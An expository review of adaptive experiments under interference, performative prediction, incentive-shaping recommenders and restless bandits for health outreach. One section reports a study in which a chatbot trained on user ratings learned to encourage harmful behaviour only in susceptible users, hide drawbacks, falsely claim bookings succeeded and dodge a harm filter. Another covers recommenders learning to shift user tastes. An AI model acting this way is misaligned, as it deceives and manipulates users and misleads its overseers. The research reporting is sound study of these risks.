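An algorithm with low expected regret can still do very badly in a single run, because a switchback makes one random draw per round for the entire population. EXP3, a standard algorithm for changing rewards, estimates what an action would have earned by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. A reward of 0.5 from an action with a 1% chance therefore counts as 50, and a few such estimates can mislead the algorithm for a long time. Jia and colleagues note that EXP3's regret can grow in proportion to T with a probability that does not shrink to zero.

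Their alternative divides the map into clusters and draws an action for each one separately, so that good and bad luck partly cancel out within a round. To estimate the effect of giving everyone an action, it uses only units whose whole surroundings received that action. Where four clusters meet, an action with a 10% chance in each cluster reaches all four with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The algorithm therefore redraws the borders partly at random every round, so that each unit often lies well inside a cluster. The chance of a usable observation is then a fixed fraction of 10%.

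When units affect each other only within a distance κ, Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, regret is at most about

√(A × T) × (1 + κ√((T/N) × log(1/δ))).

The second term in the brackets allows for bad luck. With a million units, 100 rounds, κ = 5 and δ = 1%, it is about 0.11. The corresponding term for a comparable algorithm that makes one draw per round is √log(1/δ), or about 2.1. These figures are a rough guide because the theorem leaves constants unspecified. With as many rounds as units, the second term would be 10.7, and the theorem would offer no advantage. The method therefore suits a platform that has millions of users and reconsiders its policy a hundred times.

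### Larger networks

Choosing whom to treat individually in a population of hundreds or thousands requires stronger assumptions about how spillovers work. In *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference*, Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026) make two. *Additivity* means a person's own treatment changes their outcome by the same amount whatever treatment their neighbours get. *Symmetry* means the spillover depends only on how many neighbours are treated.

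If 1,000 people have ten neighbours each, then without these assumptions there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 average rewards to learn per person, or just over two million in total. With the assumptions, each person has one direct effect and ten spillover effects, one for each number of treated neighbours from one to ten. That makes 11,000 numbers to learn, not counting the outcomes when nobody is treated, or only 11 if everyone responds in the same way.

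The algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown effects, draws one set of values from it in each round, and picks the assignment that would be best if those values were true. It then updates the distribution with everyone's outcomes. The algorithm observes the network before each round, and both the people and their links may change between rounds. Gleich and colleagues argue that this removes a contradiction in earlier methods, which need the same people in every round but assume that past treatments no longer affect them. That assumption fails in a vaccine trial, for example, because participants stay vaccinated.

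Regret here is the loss compared with the best assignment for each round's network, averaged over the possible values of the effects. For N people over T rounds, total regret grows roughly as D√(N × T), where D is the number of unknown effects, so regret per person grows roughly as D√(T/N). If everyone shares the same 11 effects, regret per person falls as the population grows, because every outcome helps the algorithm predict all the others. But if each person has 11 separate effects, D grows with N and this advantage disappears. The method also allows a middle option, in which people in the same group share effects.

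Additivity is doubtful for vaccines, since a vaccine does less for someone whose neighbours are already immune. Finding the best assignment can also take a lot of computing, and Gleich and colleagues describe this step as the main bottleneck.

### When nobody knows the network

A platform may have a list of its users' contacts, but few health programmes do, and such a list may omit the people who influence each other. One solution is to use a method that doesn't require knowing the network. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020; last revised October 2026) uses a small number of large clusters, such as regions, and assumes partial interference, meaning that spillovers between clusters are negligible.

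To find the best coverage, their method pairs two comparable regions and treats a slightly larger share of people in one than in the other. Suppose the average net benefit per person at coverage p is 4p − 3p². A region with 55% coverage then gains 1.29 per person, and one with 45% gains 1.19. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the 10-point gap in coverage gives a slope of 1, which includes both direct effects and spillovers. The slope is positive, so the operator should raise coverage. In this example, the best coverage is two thirds, with a benefit of 1.33, compared with 1.00 when everyone is treated. A trial that compared treating everyone with treating nobody would show a benefit but not that partial coverage is better.

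The method compares changes over time to separate the slope from fixed differences between regions. It still requires that the two regions would respond to extra coverage in the same way, which is hard to check with few regions.

In the adaptive version, the operator repeats the comparison over several waves and moves coverage in the direction of the slope. If the number of regions K grows in step with the number of waves, the loss compared with the best coverage shrinks at about 1/K. The main guarantee assumes that each increase in coverage helps less than the one before. A programme that works only once most people take part breaks this assumption. Its slope is near zero at low coverage, so the method could stop there.

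Viviano and Rudder tried the paired comparison in the field with Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers. The trial covered more than 250,000 farmers in 25 counties of Pakistan, some of whom received local weather forecasts. Spillovers were likely, since 80% of farmers in a survey reported sharing weather information. Extra coverage improved farmers' beliefs about the next day's weather when about 50% received forecasts, but had almost no effect at about 70%. Stopping at 70% would save roughly $1 million a year in a nationwide programme. These results concern farmers' beliefs, not their harvests. The researchers also fixed both coverage levels in advance, so the trial tested how well the method measures a slope but did not test the learning algorithm.

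Two papers from May 2026 try to choose treatments person by person without knowing who affects whom. In *Learning to target with network interference*, Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) assume that effects add up and that each person is affected by the treatments of at most s people, though one person may still influence thousands. Because effects add up, each person has a single score, the sum of the effects that treating them has on everybody. The best assignment treats exactly those with positive scores, so choosing among 2^N possible assignments for N people reduces to N separate yes-or-no decisions.

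Wang and colleagues show how much ignoring individual outcomes can increase regret. With only the population's total reward, an algorithm's worst-case regret per person is at least about √(N × T) for N people and T rounds, given enough rounds. With individual outcomes, the corresponding limit is √(s × T), where s is the number of people whose treatment affects each person. For 10,000 people who are each affected by four, the first limit is 50 times the second. The difference arises because the total includes the random variation of all 10,000 people, while the effect of treating one person may show up in only a few of them.

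If the network is known, their algorithm randomizes each person's treatment until the data clearly show whether the score is positive or negative, then fixes that treatment. It nearly reaches the √(s × T) limit, but the proof requires at least N × s rounds, which is 40,000 in the same example. If the network is unknown, the algorithm first explores, then estimates the links with the Lasso and commits to a treatment for each person. Its regret is then about (s × T)^(2/3) per person.

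They simulated 100 people for 20,000 rounds, and then populations of up to 900. The unknown-network algorithm's regret per person stayed almost flat as the population grew. They also ran simulations with made-up treatment effects on real social networks from 74 Indian villages, each with 77 to 356 households. In both settings, the algorithm that saw only the total did worst, and knowing the network helped. Exploration lasted only 200 or 300 rounds in these runs, while the theorem's formula gives about 5,400 for the 100-person simulation, so they do not test the algorithm exactly as the theorem describes it.

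The other paper, *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky, 2026), extends Thompson sampling to cases where the network is unknown. For each pair of people, the algorithm checks whether their past outcomes fit better with or without a link between them. It then draws a plausible network and plausible effects, and picks the best assignment for that draw. If effects are additive, total regret is at most about R√(N × B × T), where B is the largest number of people the operator can treat in a round and R is the most the population can lose in one round. This bound holds for exact draws, but the algorithm's draws are approximate, and whether the bound still holds for them is an open question.

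For more general spillovers, they analyse a method that first treats each person alone for many rounds to see who else responds. This exploration can require more rounds than the whole experiment has. With 121 people and 10,000 rounds, if the smallest spillover is half the standard deviation of the noise, the formula requires 602 rounds per person. The total is 72,842 rounds, about seven times the number available.

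A simulation with eight people tested how much the additivity assumption matters. In it, some pairs of treated neighbours had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects. The table gives the median regret after 2,000 rounds across 30 trials.

| Algorithm | Weak joint effects (about 3.5% of reward) | Strong joint effects (25–30% of reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, correct model | 141 | 134 |
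| Thompson sampling, effects assumed to add up | 101 | 4,358 |
| Each person treated alone first | 1,276 | 1,833 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1,571 | 2,435 |

The simpler model had only 36 numbers to learn instead of 204, so it did best when joint effects were weak, but it did far worse than every alternative when joint effects were strong. An operator who does not know the network is unlikely to know which case applies.

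The same paper reports tests on two real networks with simulated outcomes, one of 63 Indian village households and one of 121 pupils at a school in the anti-conflict programme. After 10,000 rounds, the paper's algorithm had about four times the regret of an algorithm that knew the network. The regret of an algorithm that ignored spillovers kept growing linearly. Further simulations included up to 1,000 people.

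The next table sets the guarantees side by side, again without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Benchmark | What the operator must know or assume | Regret per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, known network | best joint assignment | who affects whom | (A^s × T)^(2/3) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, unknown network | best joint assignment | at most s units affect each one | N^(1/3) × (A^s × T)^(2/3) |
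| Jia and colleagues | best single action for everyone | locations, and how influence fades | √(A × T) |
| Gleich and colleagues, known network | best assignment for each round's network | the network in each round, and the form of spillovers | D√(T/N) |
| Wang and colleagues, known network | best joint assignment | who affects whom; effects add up | √(s × T) |
| Wang and colleagues, unknown network | best joint assignment | at most s units affect each one; effects add up | (s × T)^(2/3) |
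| Gleich and colleagues, unknown network | best assignment within the budget | effects add up | R√(B × T/N) |
| Viviano and Rudder | best coverage | comparable regions with no links between them | 1/K per round |

None of these papers reports a field trial of an algorithm that adapts to spillovers while it runs. One reason may be the number of rounds required. At one decision a day, 10,000 rounds would take 27 years and 20,000 would take 55, and the people and their links would have to stay the same throughout. A website could make a decision every minute, but Wang and colleagues assume that rounds are far enough apart for the effects of earlier treatments to have worn off. Viviano and Rudder's method needs far fewer rounds because it learns only a coverage level and chooses individuals at random.

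### Low regret or reliable estimates

Operators often want to know how large an effect is as well as which action to take, but keeping regret low makes the effect harder to measure. Suppose an inferior assignment yields 0.1 less reward per round than the best one, and the average outcome varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 1. Using the inferior assignment for 100 rounds adds 10 to regret and measures its average reward with a standard error of 0.1, as large as the difference itself. Using it for 10,000 rounds lowers the standard error to 0.01 but adds 1,000 to regret. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds and so four times the regret, and a good bandit algorithm stops using the assignment long before the estimate is precise.

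*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) derives a limit of this kind for populations with spillovers. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ in the rewards of one arm. An algorithm can tell them apart only by using that arm, and low regret limits how often it can do so. The maximum information from each use grows with the number of units, so the conflict is milder in a large population.

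Adaptive data can also be biased. If an action does badly at first by chance, the algorithm may drop it, and its recorded average stays too low because no later results correct it. Viviano and Rudder guard against a related problem by adjusting each pair of regions according to the results from a different pair, so a region's coverage never depends on chance variation in its own earlier results.

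*Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* measures the size of the errors in the village of 63 households. The true direct effect was 0.51. Estimates from the adaptive data were typically off by 0.039, and estimates from a separate randomised phase of the same length by 0.037, so adapting barely increased the error. Most of the error came from mistakes in the learned network, since the randomised data gave an error of only 0.002 when Gleich and colleagues supplied the true network. The effect of treating everyone instead of nobody was 1.00, and here the randomised phase reduced the error by about 40%, from 0.129 to 0.076. But it meant treating households at random for as many rounds again, after the algorithm had already learned whom to treat.

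## When the policy changes the people it learns from

Most of the algorithms described so far assume that earlier treatments have worn off before the next round, but the effects of a social media feed can last longer. Someone who watches ten cooking videos this week may want more of them next week, and the ranking system will train on next week's clicks. The policy has then changed the person whose behaviour it predicts. This differs from a spillover because it can happen even when the feed has only one user.

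*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. The mix of users can change, for example when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Individual users' interests can also change. Such changes are not bad in themselves. For example, a working collision warning prevents the crash it predicts by getting the driver to brake.

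### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, the designer looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results when model θ is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

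PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because retraining treats the current data as fixed, while the optimal model depends on how each alternative would change the data.

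A version of the paper's biased-coin example shows the difference. Suppose half of a platform's users are politics fans. A model predicts that a fan will click on today's political video with probability 0.5 + θ and that anyone else will click with probability 0.5 − θ, where θ is the only number it learns. If predictions had no influence, 70% of fans and 30% of the others would click, and the best θ would be 0.2. But the platform shows more politics to people it expects to click, which changes the true probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2θ for fans and 0.3 − 0.2θ for the others.

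If the platform starts with θ = 0.2, 74% of fans click, so retraining raises θ to 0.24. Then 74.8% click, and retraining raises θ to 0.248. With further retraining, θ approaches 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that 75% of fans will click.

| Model | θ | Prediction for fans | Fans who click | Others who click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.194 |
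| Stable model | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimal model, which is the one with the lowest performative risk, makes exaggerated predictions yet has the smallest error. Its predictions push both groups' click probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The optimal model therefore drives fans and non-fans further apart than the stable model does.

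Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in θ, with the shift measured by the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

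If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app publishes the probability that a bridge will be jammed. If the figure is at least 50%, all drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. If the figure is lower, they all use the bridge and it jams. Each retrained model therefore keeps predicting the opposite of the previous one.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with larger ε in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

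Suppose a platform chooses the number s of science videos to show each user, and its profit is d × s − s²/2, where d is the user's demand. For any fixed demand, the best choice is s = d. But suppose people acquire the taste by watching, so that demand is 0.75 × s. A platform that starts with eight videos measures a demand of 6 and cuts back to six, then measures 4.5 and cuts back again, and so on toward zero. Its actual profit is 0.75s² − 0.5s² = 0.25s², so every cut reduces it.

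Later work, including *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), improves convergence by retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. The original theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever people saw before it. This assumption is doubtful for tastes and habits, which can outlast the policy that formed them.

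### Gaining by changing tastes

Retraining responds to changes in users' behaviour, but a system rewarded for later engagement can also gain by causing those changes. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 40% of angry political videos, but the political figure rises to 70% after the user has seen ten of them. A system rewarded only for the next click shows gardening. Over 100 videos, gardening gets 50 clicks and politics gets 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.7 = 67, so a system rewarded for all 100 shows politics. It can learn to change the user's tastes without being programmed to, because doing so gets more clicks.

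For the same reason, a phone call to a mother who had stopped listening was worth a whole week of listening in the mMitra example. But ARMMAN wants mothers to keep listening, whereas the feed's user never asked to develop a taste for angry politics.

Krueger and colleagues show that rewarding only the next click, an obvious remedy, can fail. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning process does not respond to it, and they test whether a change in training can reveal it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to "defect" or "cooperate". Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

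Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. One reason is that learners that had invested in later rewards scored better by the time they were compared. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to cooperate several times in a row, so it credited each cooperation with the reward from the previous one.

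Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation applies the idea to news. At each step, a user arrives, the system chooses the top article, and the user clicks according to their current interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article's topic. Their interest in the topic rises either way. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each and compared the recommenders every ten steps.

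Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, and it also made the mix of users change faster and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, while less accurate ones caused less drift than with ordinary training.

The simulation shows that selecting among models can restore an incentive that the designer left out of the reward. A platform would be doing the same kind of selection if it trained several rankers on the next click alone, then kept whichever had the most active users after a month. The simulation is not evidence that real feeds change tastes, because Krueger and colleagues built that effect into it.

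Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that a learner does not benefit from changing its users. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

### Taking away the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the difficulty of specifying which preferences a user ought to have. It calls a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. The proposed method removes the agent's incentive to influence that part.

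A *path-specific objective* excludes any effect that an action has on the reward through the delicate state. During training, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate state had followed a default course, regardless of what the agent did. The default can be the state's current value, a rule for how it tends to change, or a simulation of what would happen under a trusted policy. In the gardening example, the designer could fix the click rates at 50% and 40%. A hundred political videos would then score 40 instead of 67, so gardening would score higher.

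Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. With a path-specific objective that treats the person as still in the way after a push, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It adapts to the person's position without trying to control it, so it also has no reason to pull the person out.

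They then repeated Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation 100 times. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. All three defaults reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

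Preferences still drifted under every method. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them more because it repeatedly shows people their favourite topics. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can disprove stability but that proving it seems hard. They suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable because people already face many different influences.

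The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. The designer needs a causal model of how actions affect preferences and some way to observe those preferences. Experiments alone cannot identify the required effects over more than one step. Someone has to make the ethical choice of which parts of a person's life count as delicate.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot developer can train a model on the thumbs up or down that users give its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they collected conversations and simulated ratings and trained the model on both.

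In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about harmful temptations such as drug use. Some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with everyone else. It recognised them from cues in their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

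An example with invented approval rates shows why training leads there. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time, while susceptible users approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
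| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

Targeting susceptible users earns the highest score, and a developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement. General safety tests may not reveal this targeting either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

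In another setting, the model could change what simulated users did. They asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to react this way.

Attempts to prevent these behaviours had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped, but it backfired in a test where the chatbot's booking tool failed. The chatbot trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than the false claims of successful bookings it learned to make without the filter.

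No real users took part, so the study shows what such training can produce but not how common those results are. Real users encountered a milder problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering.

### Field experiments on feeds

Outside researchers can rarely change a platform's own ranking system, so they use other methods. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, preprint 2024, published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange participants' feeds on X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) did the same on three platforms, with five ranking methods that favoured constructive posts, surprising political posts or reliable news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026)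 paid users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

| Experiment | Participants | Treatment | Main effects | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | likes, reposts, time on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | likes, reposts, time on X |
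| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | up to 6 months | gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy, support for political violence |
| Gauthier and colleagues, users of the chronological feed | 1,206 | 7 weeks of the algorithm | political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | hostility between parties, party allegiance, wellbeing |
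| Gauthier and colleagues, users of the algorithmic feed | 3,759 | 7 weeks without the algorithm | none | all of the above outcomes |

The participant numbers include control groups, and degrees refer to a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for seeing fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Seeing more hostile posts had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 while people were using the feed. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

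Stray and colleagues' longer trial gives no sign that the effect on hostility builds up over time, though it used different ranking methods and could not alter feeds on phones. The overall effect on polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement.

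An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, supports the same conclusion. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed favoured posts that drew engagement, one was chronological, and one made the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies less prominent. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* explains that this last feed did not assess the content of posts. Both alternatives to engagement ranking showed people less contentious material without reducing their enjoyment.

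The evidence on wellbeing is weaker. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found a significant effect. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared 81,345 Bluesky users who engaged with news feeds with 83,711 similar users who did not. They found more depression, stress and anxiety among the news users, but less loneliness. Matching can account only for recorded differences, so people who were already anxious may have been more drawn to the news.

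Gauthier and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence of lasting feedback. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These choices changed what a chronological feed would show them afterwards, raising the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off had no similar effect, although that comparison included three times as many people.

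If people keep following the accounts they followed before, the same chronological feed shows different posts to people with different histories, which contradicts the assumption in performative prediction. These lasting follows could also explain why an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from switching off their algorithms. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may respond differently from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

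The experiment does not show that X gained anything from the change in attitudes. The algorithm promoted posts with far more likes, reposts and comments, which were also more conservative on average. A political shift could be a side effect of that ranking, a kind of harm that path-specific objectives do not prevent.

### From some users to everyone

All of these trials changed the feeds of a small fraction of a platform's users. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate the further effects of changing everyone's feed. They expect that doing so would reduce polarisation more, partly because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising. In a small trial, this effect would mostly reach people outside the trial.

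Writers and video makers may also adapt, but only once enough feeds have changed. Suppose an angry post gets 1,000 views and a calm one 800 under the old ranking, but 500 and 900 under the new one. If 1% of users have the new ranking, the angry post still gets 995 views and the calm one 801. The angry post gets more views until a third of users have the new ranking. A trial on even 30% of users would therefore show no change in what people post, although calm posts would get more views than angry ones after a full release.

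A feed built from scratch still has this problem. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed for academic papers, warns of interference and of *symbiosis bias*, which arises when algorithms under comparison learn from each other's data. If a new ranker tries unfamiliar posts and the old one trains on the resulting clicks, the old one improves too, and the trial understates the new one's benefit.

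Browser extensions are also limited because, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) points out, outside researchers lack full access to a platform's models and to the posts it could have shown. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, had to take additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds. A platform changing its own ranking could use every available post, so its results might differ even for a single user.

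Feedback can also make measurements within a trial harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that added sleep reminders to a video feed. As a check, the researchers looked for changes at the top of the feed, where reminders rarely appeared, and found none. But they had records only of the first 20 recommendations per user per day, and up to 80–90% of those might already have reflected a reminder seen in an earlier session.

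Some of Stray's team are building a recommender for general use on Bluesky and related apps, according to Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. It could reach more people than a trial with paid volunteers. But if users choose the feed themselves, a simple comparison with everyone else will mix the feed's effect with their reasons for choosing it.

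## Health and welfare programmes that share a limited budget

ARMMAN can make only a limited number of calls each week to the mothers in its programme. Under a shared budget like this, a mother's outcome may depend only on her own treatment, but whether she gets that treatment depends on who else needs it.

Trials can deal with a shared budget more easily than with interference between participants. If researchers give each trial group its own allowance of calls, calls to one group don't reduce the number available to another. Separate allowances would not help if mothers in different groups passed advice to one another.

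### The restless bandit

In the simplest bandit, an arm stays the same unless the algorithm chooses it, but people change even when no one intervenes. A mother who has stopped listening to health messages may start again without a call, and one who listens may stop. The statistician Peter Whittle introduced the *restless bandit* in 1988 to model such cases. Each of N people has a separate MDP with two possible actions, help or no help. Everyone's state can change in every round under either action, but the probabilities depend on the action. The operator can help at most k people per round and wants the largest total reward over time.

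The operator could solve each person's MDP separately if there were no limit, but the limit makes the value of calling one person depend on the state of everyone else. Finding the exact optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, so no known method for doing so stays fast as the population grows.

Whittle's solution is to calculate an index for each person separately, then help the k people with the highest values. The index is defined using a hypothetical reward that the operator receives in every round in which it leaves that person alone. The *Whittle index* of the person's current state is the smallest reward that makes leaving them alone as good as helping them.

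Suppose three patients have stopped taking a medicine and a nurse can make one call a week. Each week a patient takes the medicine is worth 1, and calling someone who is already taking it has no effect.

| Patient | Chance of resuming, no call | Chance of resuming, call | Chance of continuing once resumed | Gain next week | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
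| Ben | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Cleo | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Let u be a patient's chance of resuming without a call, c the chance with a call, and s the chance of continuing. If future weeks count at full value, the index of a patient who has stopped is

W = (c − u) / (1 − (s − u)).

The top line is the gain next week, and the bottom line accounts for how long the gain lasts. For Ben, s − u is 0.8, so getting him back on the medicine adds an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 weeks of treatment, and raising the chance of that by 0.3 adds an average of 1.5 weeks.

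A nurse who phones the patient least likely to resume the medicine without a call would pick Cleo, but a call hardly helps her. A nurse who looks only at next week would pick Ana, who has an even chance of resuming without a call and often stops again. A nurse who follows the index would pick Ben. If he resumes, his index falls to zero, and next week's call goes to Ana, or to Cleo if Ana has resumed too.

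The index rule can miss the best policy, although under some conditions it approaches the best as the numbers of people and calls grow together. It also requires *indexability*, which means that once the credit is high enough to make helping someone unattractive, raising it further never makes helping them attractive again. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* simulated mixtures of people like Ana, who recover by themselves, and people like Ben, who may drop out for good. Looking only one week ahead could do worse than choosing at random, while the index rule did well throughout.

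Treatments can be more complicated than a phone call. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) considers treatments that occupy a place until the patient leaves, so admitting someone today uses capacity that later patients might need. The standard model ignores this. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) adds a third state because two states cannot represent different degrees of illness.

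### Phone calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN does not know any mother's transition probabilities in advance and has too little time with each mother to learn them. For the 2021 pilot, researchers sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls. They estimated one set of probabilities per cluster, then used registration details such as age, education and income to assign each new mother to a cluster. With two states per cluster, the system needed only 80 index values.

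The pilot ran for seven weeks and counted *engagement drops*, the weeks of listening lost compared with each mother's state at the start.

| Group | Mothers | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls chosen by Whittle index | 7,668 | 622 | 32.0% |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 7,668 | 101 | 5.2% |
| No calls from ARMMAN | 7,667 | (1,944 drops occurred) | |

Staff made about 1,575 calls to each of the first two groups, which works out to about 0.4 weeks of listening saved per call chosen by the algorithm, compared with 0.06 per call made in order of enrolment. The algorithm's advantage over no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but its advantage over calls in order of enrolment was less certain (p = 0.098).

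A later trial with 9,000 mothers tested *decision-focused learning*. The original method trains a model to predict transition probabilities accurately, then ranks mothers by the resulting indices. Decision-focused learning trains the model to maximise the estimated listening that its ranking would produce, so a prediction error matters only if it leads to worse choices about whom to call. The trial had three groups of 3,000 mothers. For six weeks, staff made 300 calls a week to each of two groups and none to the third. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 engagement drops in the group without calls. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, or about 31%, and the original method prevented 181, or 10%. The original method had achieved 32% in the pilot, so its success with one intake of mothers poorly predicted its success with another.

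Neither method explores. Each week, the system calls the mothers with the highest indices, using probabilities that researchers estimated beforehand. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that they trained the model for a January 2022 trial on data from the April 2021 pilot, and for another trial in May on data from the January trial. If the model wrongly predicts that calls don't help a certain kind of mother, the system will rarely call such mothers and so will collect little evidence of the mistake.

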